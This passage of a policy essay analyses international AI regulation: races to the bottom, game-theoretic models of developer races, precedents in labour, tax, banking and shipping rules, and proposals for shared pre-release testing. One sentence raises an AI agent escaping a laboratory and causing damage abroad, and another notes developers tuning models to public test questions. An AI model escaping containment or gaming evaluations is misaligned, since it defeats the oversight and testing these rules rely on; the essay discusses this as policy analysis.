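The draft treaty carries a similar risk. A state that has not signed it may regard the bombing of its data centres as aggression. Scher and colleagues invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not obviously an armed attack. They also cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike India or Russia, though, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. They reply that force must be a last resort and that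 clear warnings make deterrence more effective. That may be true for a small country facing the United States and China together, but it is much less reassuring if one of those two is the suspect.

Inspections could settle a false alarm between Washington and Beijing before either attacked. Under the draft, however, inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. On a council of two, no majority could overrule the suspected country. Giving each country an automatic right to inspect the other, within the draft's existing limit of 20 such inspections a year, would fix this. Otherwise, a government that suspected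 a secret project but could not prove it from abroad would have to choose between trusting its rival and sabotaging the project.

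## Whether weak rules abroad pull AI rules down

The Trump administration opposes strict AI rules partly because China might not adopt them. For much the same reason, supporters of a treaty argue that no government can regulate frontier AI alone. Both sides assume that weak rules in one country weaken the rules in others.

Weak rules abroad could pull AI rules down in three ways. Companies could move their work to the laxer country. Governments could weaken their rules for fear that companies will leave, whether or not any would. Or companies and their allies could cite a foreign rival to defeat a rule they would have opposed anyway. An agreement with China would do most to ease governments' fears. It would do less to counter lobbying, since a company that wants to avoid a rule can usually find another argument against it.

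### A game between two governments

The table shows, in numbers, what one government gets from choosing strict or lax rules for AI developers. The other government faces the same choices.

| | If the other is strict | If the other is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 3 | 1 |
| Lax | 4 | 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Being lax always pays one point more, so both governments get 2 when they could have had 3.

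Now suppose that a strict government restricts access to its market for products from lax countries, and that this costs a lax rival 2 points. Being lax against a strict government is now worth 2 instead of 4, so being strict, which is worth 3, is better. Against a lax government, being lax is still worth 2 and being strict is worth 1. Each government now wants to match the other, which makes this an assurance game. If a government thinks the other will be strict with probability *p*, being strict is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and being lax is worth 2, so being strict is better if *p* is above one half.

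If losing access lowers a lax country's payoff by *k* points, being strict is the better choice only when *p* is above 1/*k*. A penalty of 1 point or less is therefore never enough to make strictness the better choice, while a penalty of 4 is enough whenever *p* is above 25%. Access rules could also protect the strict country's own companies from being undercut at home. If this raised the payoff for being strict alone from 1 to more than 2, a penalty of 2 would be enough to make both governments choose strict rules, whatever they expected of each other.

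This assumes that both governments do better when both are strict. In a 1996 analysis of competition over environmental rules, the legal scholar Swire considered an objection to this assumption from his fellow scholar Richard Revesz. Revesz argued that a state that lets a factory pollute suffers much of the pollution itself, so it may have good reasons to accept some in exchange for jobs. Competition between states could then produce about the right amount of regulation. The objection is weaker for frontier AI, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory may do most of its damage in other countries.

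### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

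A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *n* teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous when it does, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

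Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1, which means that the most a team could gain from skill equals the most it could gain by dropping all precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
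| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster in every row, and going from two teams to five raises it. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Surprisingly, more information raises the risk. With *μ* = 2, two bitter rivals take full precautions if they know neither team's capability, but the chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

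In the last case, the leader gives up only as much safety as it must to stay ahead. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of 0.3 when *e* is 1 and 0.6 when *e* is 0.5. Amodei's argument that a lead can make room for caution also holds in this model, but the amount of caution depends on how hostile the rivals are.

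The model is deliberately simple, and some of its assumptions make the race look worse than a real one might be. Safety precautions always slow a team down, so no team benefits from a precaution that also makes its product more reliable. The race has a single finish line and no regulator. The teams cannot make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move them away from the dangerous outcome. The result about information applies to teams that learn how close the race is and remain free to respond by cutting safety, so it is a poor argument against monitoring an agreed limit.

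The teams in the model could all be in the same country. If they were five companies in California, for example, a treaty with China would not stop them from racing.

### What happened to labour standards

Developing countries compete for foreign factories, and weak labour rights may help attract them. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards*, studied 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They used an index of 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as limits on strikes and unions. They estimated how much each country's score followed the average score of all the others, giving more weight to larger economies.

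A country's own score fell by about 0.41 points when every other country's fell by one. A typical fall elsewhere, of one standard deviation, lowered a country's score by 3.8%. The effect was mostly in enforcement. With the same weights, there was no significant effect on the laws themselves, which suggests that governments kept respectable laws on the books and ignored violations. Countries that ratified the main international conventions on union rights even tended to have better laws and worse practice.

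Competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. A typical fall in enforcement elsewhere in the group lowered a country's own enforcement by 4.3% if its standards were weak, compared with 0.8% if they were stronger. Davies and Vadlamannati's journal version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (2013), covered 135 countries and again found the strongest competition among developing countries with weak standards.

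These results are less solid than they look because they depend on how the analysis controls for time. When Davies and Vadlamannati replaced a steady time trend with a separate adjustment for each year, the estimated effect became strongly negative. They explain that the yearly adjustment creates its own bias, because a country with high standards is automatically compared with a lower average of the others. Their explanation is reasonable, but the finding still depends on which method is used.

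Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, criticise the earlier work for not separating races to the bottom from races to the top. If Vietnam improves workers' rights after Thailand does, the earlier method counts this as evidence of interdependence, even though standards have risen. They looked only at what countries did after their competitors' standards had got worse. They also measured competition more carefully, by how similar two countries' exports were and how much each sold. They found no race to the bottom in two samples covering most of the world over nearly three decades.

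Their study concerns competition for export markets, while Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, so both could be right. In preliminary work, Im and McLaren (2021) found no strong effect of globalisation on labour rights through either route they measured. They found tentative signs that it raised standards in countries whose competitors for investment were nearby and lowered them where competitors were far away, but all the effects were small.

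Competition may also stop governments from raising standards in the first place, which economists and lawyers call regulatory chill. This is much harder to detect, and Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi quote two scholars who compare looking for it to listening for a bell that does not ring. They suggest testing for it indirectly, by checking whether countries improve their standards after their competitors do.

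For AI, the bigger worry is probably that weak rules abroad will deter governments from adopting new rules, not that they will lead to repeal, because most governments had few rules on frontier models to weaken. The evidence so far is limited and indirect. China already requires chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. If fear of lax Chinese rules were the main reason Washington hasn't regulated, that requirement might have made some difference, but American officials have not treated it as a reason to regulate. However, the Chinese assessments deal largely with political content, so they may not reassure Washington.

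### Pollution and corporate tax

American states enforce many federal pollution rules themselves, so researchers can use them to test whether neighbours undercut each other. If states are in a race to the bottom, one that enforces more strictly than its competitors should relax, while one that is already laxer has no need to respond.

In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) looked for a race to the bottom in how US states enforced air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to one another, but not in the lopsided way a race to the bottom implies. Konisky and Neal Woods later found that pattern in 35 years of data on air pollution and surface mining. Their paper, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, also reports that states reacted more strongly to one another over mining under Republican presidents. The newer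 study suggests that how much states compete depends on the industry and on how closely Washington supervises them. It doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong, because it covers a longer period and partly different rules.

Many US states have also passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

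Governments may be competing over rules that matter less to companies than governments think. Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed the evidence on how environmental rules affect trade, jobs and the location of factories. They found short-run harm, especially in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but it was small compared with other changes in production. The OECD's *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, which collects a decade of the organisation's work, comes to a similar conclusion.

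A government can weaken its rules to keep investors who would never have left. Davies and Vadlamannati make the same point about labour rules, arguing that a race to the bottom can happen just because politicians believe investors will leave.

Corporate tax is the best example of a real race to the bottom. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2001), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates*, studied 21 rich countries between 1983 and 1999 and found that they responded to each other's rates, especially the headline rate and the average rate companies actually faced. In 2010 the British government openly said it wanted the most competitive corporate tax in the G20, and it then cut the rate from 28% to 20%, as Devereux recalls in *Tax Competition*.

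According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), the average headline corporate tax rate across the countries it covers fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019. Even this race to the bottom then stopped well above zero, with the average at 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

Tax competition is fierce partly because a company can move its profits without moving its factory. AI development is harder to move than profits but easier to move than a factory. Researchers may not want to leave San Francisco, and a large data centre takes years to build. But they can start a training run in another country without leaving their desks, so a rule that applied only where the training happened would be fairly easy to avoid. Chinese companies already do something similar when they rent American chips abroad.

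### When strict rules spread

Strict rules in one place can also lead to stricter rules elsewhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. He described how German carmakers had to meet American standards to sell cars in the United States. Once they could build cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose strict rules in Europe and some reason to want them.

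Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide because it is cheaper than making separate products for Europe. She thinks it also requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and a target of regulation, such as consumers, that cannot easily move away. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it.

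In *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, Saikawa describes the wider debate as unsettled, with mixed results for the theory that trade weakens environmental rules. Labour researchers have also looked for a California effect, in which exporting countries adopt better standards from the countries that buy their goods.

The EU tries to use its market in this way through the AI Act. The Act applies to any company that offers an AI system or model in the EU, even one based in California or Hangzhou. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. This resembles the access penalty in the two-government game, since a developer from a lax country has to comply, pay fines or leave the EU market.

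There are signs that the Brussels effect works for AI. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. But Meta refused, and Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their newest AI products in Europe. A company can switch off a chatbot for users in France much more easily than a carmaker can build a separate car for them, so AI only partly meets Bradford's last condition, that it is impractical to sell different versions in different markets.

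Some AI activity worth regulating also doesn't involve selling in Europe. The AI Act largely leaves research alone until a developer puts a product on the market. If an American company kept its strongest model in-house and used it to build the next one, there would be no product for European customers to refuse, even though this is the use that worries Amodei most. Open-weight models cause a different problem, because a Chinese developer with no European office might publish its model online and ignore a fine. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* also warns that companies can work from permissive countries and reach strict ones through intermediaries.

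### Arbitrage or fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a series of moves. A government passes a rule, and companies either comply or find a way around it. They think avoidance leaves the government with an unpleasant choice. It can tolerate the avoidance, or it can extend its enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, in which case companies may leave the market.

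A government that tolerates evasion of its AI rules gets regulatory arbitrage. If it closes every gap, companies may have to build a separate model for each country or pull out, which fragments the global AI market. Lancieri and colleagues argue in their journal article *AI regulation* (2025) that governments and companies will have to trade one risk against the other.

Suppose that in the two-government game, a strict country that shuts out a lax country's products also loses 1 point, because its citizens lose access to good AI. A strict government facing a lax one then scores 0 instead of 1. With the earlier penalty of 2 for the lax country, a government should now choose strict rules only if it sees more than a two-thirds chance that the other will do the same, up from one half. A small country with few customers is in a weaker position, because it can impose hardly any penalty and may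 lose just as many products.

Common rules would reduce both problems, and companies sometimes want them because complying with one set is cheaper. Lancieri and colleagues expect common rules mostly within groups of friendly countries. They predict that the great powers will insist on control over things like data and computing power, and will cooperate with each other only where the benefit is clear. They also worry that companies could persuade every government to adopt the same weak rules.

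Their account explains where companies offer products better than where they do research. They describe Google and Meta leaving China because of censorship, and companies withholding products from Europe, but give no example of a frontier developer moving its research to escape safety rules. Their claim that Trump's January 2025 order on AI may invite companies to shift operations to the United States is a prediction, and most of the leading companies outside China were already there.

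Regulatory arbitrage can also happen inside a single market. By one account, technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so avoided enforcement of an EU-wide law. As with labour rights, enforcement weakened even though the law stayed strict.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, sees a similar risk with AI sandboxes, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Each EU country has to set one up, and companies might shop around for the friendliest. Ahern also worries that companies won't want to use them at all, because sandboxes cannot relax the law or guarantee that a product complies. If she is right about that, companies would have little reason to shop around.

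### Who is using the China argument

United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether any particular government weakened a rule because of foreign competition. A good test of that is whether the government would have made the same change without the foreign rival.

A good example of the lobbying argument is *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. It argues that regulations in allied countries weaken American AI companies and so strengthen China. It cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models went from 3% to 13% of the world market in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. But the largest gains were in developing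 countries, where European rules would have made little difference, and the better explanation is that R1 was cheap and good. The figures show that Chinese companies compete hard, but they don't show that regulation helped them.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

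European leaders were thinking about competition. In April 2025 the European Commission published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI. In July the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused, then proposed a postponement in November. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, a problem that would have existed without competition from the United States and China.

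Competition may still explain why the EU chose to wait for the standards rather than enforce the law without them. But a government weakening its rules to compete would probably have targeted the ones that matter most to frontier developers, and the postponement left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The same amendment banned the use of AI to produce intimate imagery of people or sexual images of children. Foreign competition was probably one cause of the delay, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. If the EU postpones the delayed duties again after the standards are finished, the case for competition as the main cause will be much stronger.

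**American states and federal pre-emption.** In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, citing a race with adversaries.

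Competition with China seems to have been more an argument for the ban on state AI rules than a cause of it. Companies would want to avoid fifty different sets of rules even if China had no AI industry. Lancieri and colleagues, writing while the ban was still before Congress, saw it as bringing American policy closer to the industry's commercial interests. Almost every senator had heard the argument about China and voted to remove the ban anyway. If competition with China were weakening state rules, California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, would be one of the first places affected. But California passed a law on frontier models that September, and New York's governor signed another in December.

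Federal pre-emption could still weaken American rules, because banning state laws without passing a federal law to replace them would leave very little regulation. The ban would work much like the state laws that Woods studied, except that those left the federal minimum in place.

Competition played a much clearer role in Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge. The company used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

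Anthropic's wish to keep growing was surely part of its motive, and a cynic might say that its competitors gave it a good excuse. But a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to others that carry on, and its pause may not make the world much safer. Anthropic has not given up all restraint, since it later adopted its 14-day waiting period.

Competition from China is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic's closest competitors in February were OpenAI and Google, while Chinese models were months behind. If every Chinese developer had shut down, Anthropic would still have been racing the other two. Congress could put all three companies under the same rule without China's agreement, though the rule would become harder to defend if Chinese developers caught up.

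## What has held common rules together among rivals

Governments have agreed on common rules in other industries where each feared losing business to the others. American and Japanese regulators adopted a joint standard for bank capital in the 1980s, while their banks competed for the same borrowers. The United States and China both detain foreign ships that break the same safety conventions. In both cases, governments controlled access to a market or harbour that foreign companies needed.

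### Ways of keeping a common rule

The simplest arrangement is a minimum standard, which each government enforces on its own companies and may exceed. Governments need a measure they can all apply in the same way, such as the amount of capital a bank holds. A minimum standard fails when companies meet the measure without becoming safer, or when governments keep the law but stop enforcing it, as many did with labour rights.

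Mutual recognition of test results, which China has proposed for AI, works only if governments trust each other's examiners. For decades, most countries accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of American airliners with limited checks of their own. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. China grounded the model two days before the United States did, and investigators later found that the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing.

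A government that allows only products that follow its rules into its market, as the EU does with its AI Act, has less need to trust its rivals because it can check foreign products itself. But this works only if foreign companies want to sell there.

Members of a club share a benefit and admit others only on certain terms. A club loses influence if outsiders can get the benefit elsewhere or form their own club, and AI now has two rival clubs, the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica and China's WAICO. Pax Silica's members, which include India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, plan a working group on AI security, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). By August, Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington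 tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Neither club is known to require developers to pass a safety test.

Governments can also set up a shared technical body, where their specialists meet regularly and write detailed standards. Politicians and lobbyists often find the details hard to contest. But the body usually cannot make anyone adopt the standards, and it tends to stall when the real disagreement is political.

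In the two-government game, market access and clubs change what a government gains by being lax, while shared tests and technical bodies mostly help each government see what the other is doing.

### The Basel accord of 1988

A bank's capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $100 of loans and $4 of capital becomes insolvent once it loses more than $4. Its owners may still prefer $4 of capital to $8, because if the loans earn $1 a year after costs, their return is 25% with $4 and 12.5% with $8. A country that requires more capital than others can therefore put its own banks at a disadvantage.

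In the early 1980s, after several Latin American countries stopped paying their debts, the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund. Congress agreed but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks. The banks objected that they were already struggling against foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement, according to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

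Bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries met regularly in Basel, Switzerland, but for several years could not agree on a common standard. In January 1987, American and British regulators announced one of their own. Large international banks needed to do business in New York and London, and now had reason to fear they would have to meet the Anglo-American standard there. Japan could either accept a rule others had written or help change it. It reached an agreement with the two countries later that year, and the Basel committee issued a common standard in July 1988.

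Japan won a concession in return. Its banks owned large blocks of shares bought long before at much lower prices, and the accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gains as capital. Banks also had until the end of 1992 to comply fully. Much of the capital from share gains disappeared when Japanese share prices collapsed in 1990.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the Basel accord offered no joint gains. In their view, American politicians wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and they got an agreement only after using American market power to rule out the status quo. This convincingly explains the pressure on Japan, but Japan may still have gained from safer banks. Its banking crisis in the 1990s suggests that its banks had too little capital. For AI, the more worrying difference is that Japan was an American ally whose banks badly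 needed access to New York. Chinese AI developers depend much less on American customers, though many want American chips.

According to the Cato Institute's article, more than 100 countries adopted the Basel accord's standards, far more than had negotiated them. China had no part in the original talks, but it later based its own capital rules on the accord and joined the Basel committee in 2009.

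The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset by its supposed risk.

| Borrower of $100 million | Risk weight | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government of a rich country | 0% | None |
| Bank in a rich country | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Households with mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Private company | 100% | $8 million |

Banks soon learned to exploit these crude categories. A loan to a safe company required as much capital as a loan to a struggling company that paid far more interest. A bank could therefore sell its safe loans, replace them with risky ones, and report the same capital ratio.

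Promises to lend were even easier to exploit. If a bank promised to lend a company up to $100 million at any time in the next two years, the promise counted as half a loan and required $4 million of capital. A promise that lasted a year or less required none. Banks therefore offered promises for 364 days and renewed them. Before 2007 they made many such promises to off-balance-sheet companies that borrowed short-term to buy mortgage securities. When investors stopped lending to those companies, the risk came back to the banks, which held little capital against it.

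The committee's next version of the accord, published in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate many risks. This made the weights more precise but also gave banks a new way to lower their capital requirements.

### Inspecting ships in harbour

A merchant ship mainly follows the safety law of the country where its owner registers it, known as its flag state. Owners can choose among many flags, and some countries earn fees by registering ships they rarely inspect. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

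France could inspect ships registered in Liberia when they entered French ports, even though it could not make Liberia regulate them more strictly. Such inspections are called port state control. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), agreeing to check foreign ships against the same international conventions and share the results.

An inspector first checks a ship's certificates and general condition. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the ship more closely and can detain it until the owner fixes any serious defects. Each day of detention costs the owner money, and a ship that keeps failing can lose access to every port in the region. An owner cannot avoid inspection by registering a ship in a country outside the main conventions, because the conventions require inspectors to treat it no more favourably than any other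 ship.

In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections, found defects in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026). They also banned ships 19 times, which the Paris MoU (2026) described as a rise after several years of relatively low figures.

A flag state's poor safety record can affect every ship that flies its flag. The Paris MoU places flag states on a white, grey or black list based on three years of inspections and detentions, leaving out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. Inspectors pay more attention to ships from poorly ranked flags, which makes lax registries less attractive to shipowners.

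The ranking method allows for bad luck. It traditionally treats a 7% detention rate as normal and blacklists a flag with *N* inspections only if its detentions exceed 0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*). With 100 inspections the limit is 11.7, so a flag with 11 detentions goes on the grey list and one with 12 on the black list.

Other regions have copied the system. China belongs to the Tokyo MoU, which covers the Asia-Pacific. Its members carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to the group's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. China has 58 inspection units and tracks how Chinese-flagged ships perform in foreign ports, according to CNSS's *2025 China Port State Control Data Analysis Annual Report Officially Released* (2026).

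The United States belongs to neither the Paris nor the Tokyo agreement and runs its own inspection programme. It carried out 8,999 safety examinations in 2025 and detained 77 ships, a rate of less than 1%, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). The United States and China can therefore enforce the same conventions on each other's ships without relying on each other's inspectors.

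It is harder to measure how much safer these inspections have made shipping. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* credits them with helping to eliminate substandard ships and reports a strong correlation between detention and casualty rates. But better ship designs or stricter insurers could have lowered both. Detention rates also depend on which ships inspectors choose. The Paris detention rate was 4.25% in 2022, 3.81% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024 (Paris MoU, 2025), and 4.18% in 2025. This could mean either that ships have stopped getting safer or that inspectors have become better at finding substandard ones.

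Owners can also move bad ships to less demanding routes, as many owners of tankers carrying sanctioned oil have done. Detention rates vary by region. In the Black Sea the rate reached 9.07% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, though this appears to be a share of ships rather than of inspections.

### What the international AI bodies can require

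The AI bodies have much weaker powers than a port inspector.

| Body | What it can require | Of whom | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International network of AI institutes | Nothing; it publishes guidance | Nobody | Member | Not a member |
| AI summits | Nothing; promises are voluntary | Nobody | Signed the 2023 declaration but not the 2025 one | Signed both |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing; it publishes reports | Nobody | Voted against appointing its members | Has an expert on it |
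| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing; it hosts discussions | Nobody | Entitled to take part | Entitled to take part |
| Council of Europe convention | Laws and other measures to manage AI risks, once in force | Governments that ratify it | Signed but has not ratified | Has not signed |

The network of institutes is the closest of these to the Basel committee. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego a year later, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan,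 Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

In the network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. They recorded choices that could affect its scores, such as how much randomness they allowed in its answers, according to Singapore AISI. None of the tests measured danger, but the exercise addressed a problem that any common safety test would face, which is that results depend on how the test is run. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A team that lets it try once will usually see it fail, while a team that lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. The two teams could report their results honestly and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

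The network later tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The United States is not among the participants listed in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The next exercise, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States is also absent from the list of participants that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave for that exercise.

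In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It explains how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Governments would need to agree on such methods before they could recognise each other's tests. But the guidance doesn't oblige any member to accept another's results or any developer to submit a model.

At the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. At the Seoul summit six months later, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. China signed the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Governments met again in New Delhi a year later.

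The summits gathered promises from most of the leading companies but created no way to enforce them. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, but when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, no summit body could decide whether it had broken them.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reported. But the panel's power is modest. It assesses existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and has no right to inspect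 laboratories.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after its organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This suggests that a strict safety rule would be hard to pass there, even without American opposition.

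Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, told the Dialogue that countries in the Global South generally lack the ability to evaluate and audit AI systems, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. These countries would have to rely on tests done elsewhere.

The UN is China's preferred forum, but *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock admitted in Geneva that agreement among all 193 members is "almost impossible". The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027.

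**The Council of Europe's AI convention** would bind governments, but by late October 2026 it was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Of its 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council could invite China to join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every party agreed.

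The Council of Europe (2024) treaty on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius, requires governments, "where appropriate", to make developers test AI systems before first use. It largely exempts research on systems that developers have not yet made available. It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

Under the convention, each government can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University in Sweden, examined the available negotiating documents and found that governments had weakened the convention's protections during the talks. Even if the convention takes effect, it will do little to control a frontier model that a company keeps in-house.

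### What a rule on pre-release testing could use

The Basel accord suggests that several governments could start requiring developers to test every frontier model for dangerous biological and cyber abilities before release, without waiting for the whole world to join. If the United States and the EU agreed on a standard and applied it to every model sold in their markets, most leading developers outside China would have to meet it. So would Chinese companies that wanted customers in those markets.

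Oatley and Nabors describe the Basel accord as a way to help American banks, and an AI standard written without China could similarly look like an attempt to protect American companies. Giving China a say in the tests and time to adapt would make the standard look less protectionist.

Port state control, under which countries inspect foreign ships in their ports, offers a way to apply common AI rules to countries that refuse to join. Each member government could test foreign models and treat those from non-members no more favourably than those from members. It could also publish the results and test companies with bad records more often. If a model failed, it could keep the model off cloud services until the developer fixed it. Blocking would work less well for open-weight models, which users could still download.

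Governments should also expect developers to exploit the tests, as banks exploited the risk weights. If the rule covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer could stop just below that level. If the test questions were public, developers could tune their models to them, as some Chinese labs may already have done unintentionally. Regulators would need to keep some questions secret and replace them often, but a foreign government would then struggle to tell whether a secret test was any good.

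Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to disclose their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details about weapons, hacking and ways around a model's safeguards, according to UK AISI. The American and Chinese governments could agree on how many attempts to allow, each write secret questions on the same subjects, and test an open-weight model that both can already download. Comparing the scores would show whether their tests were similar enough to consider mutual recognition, without either side sharing its questions or a closed model.

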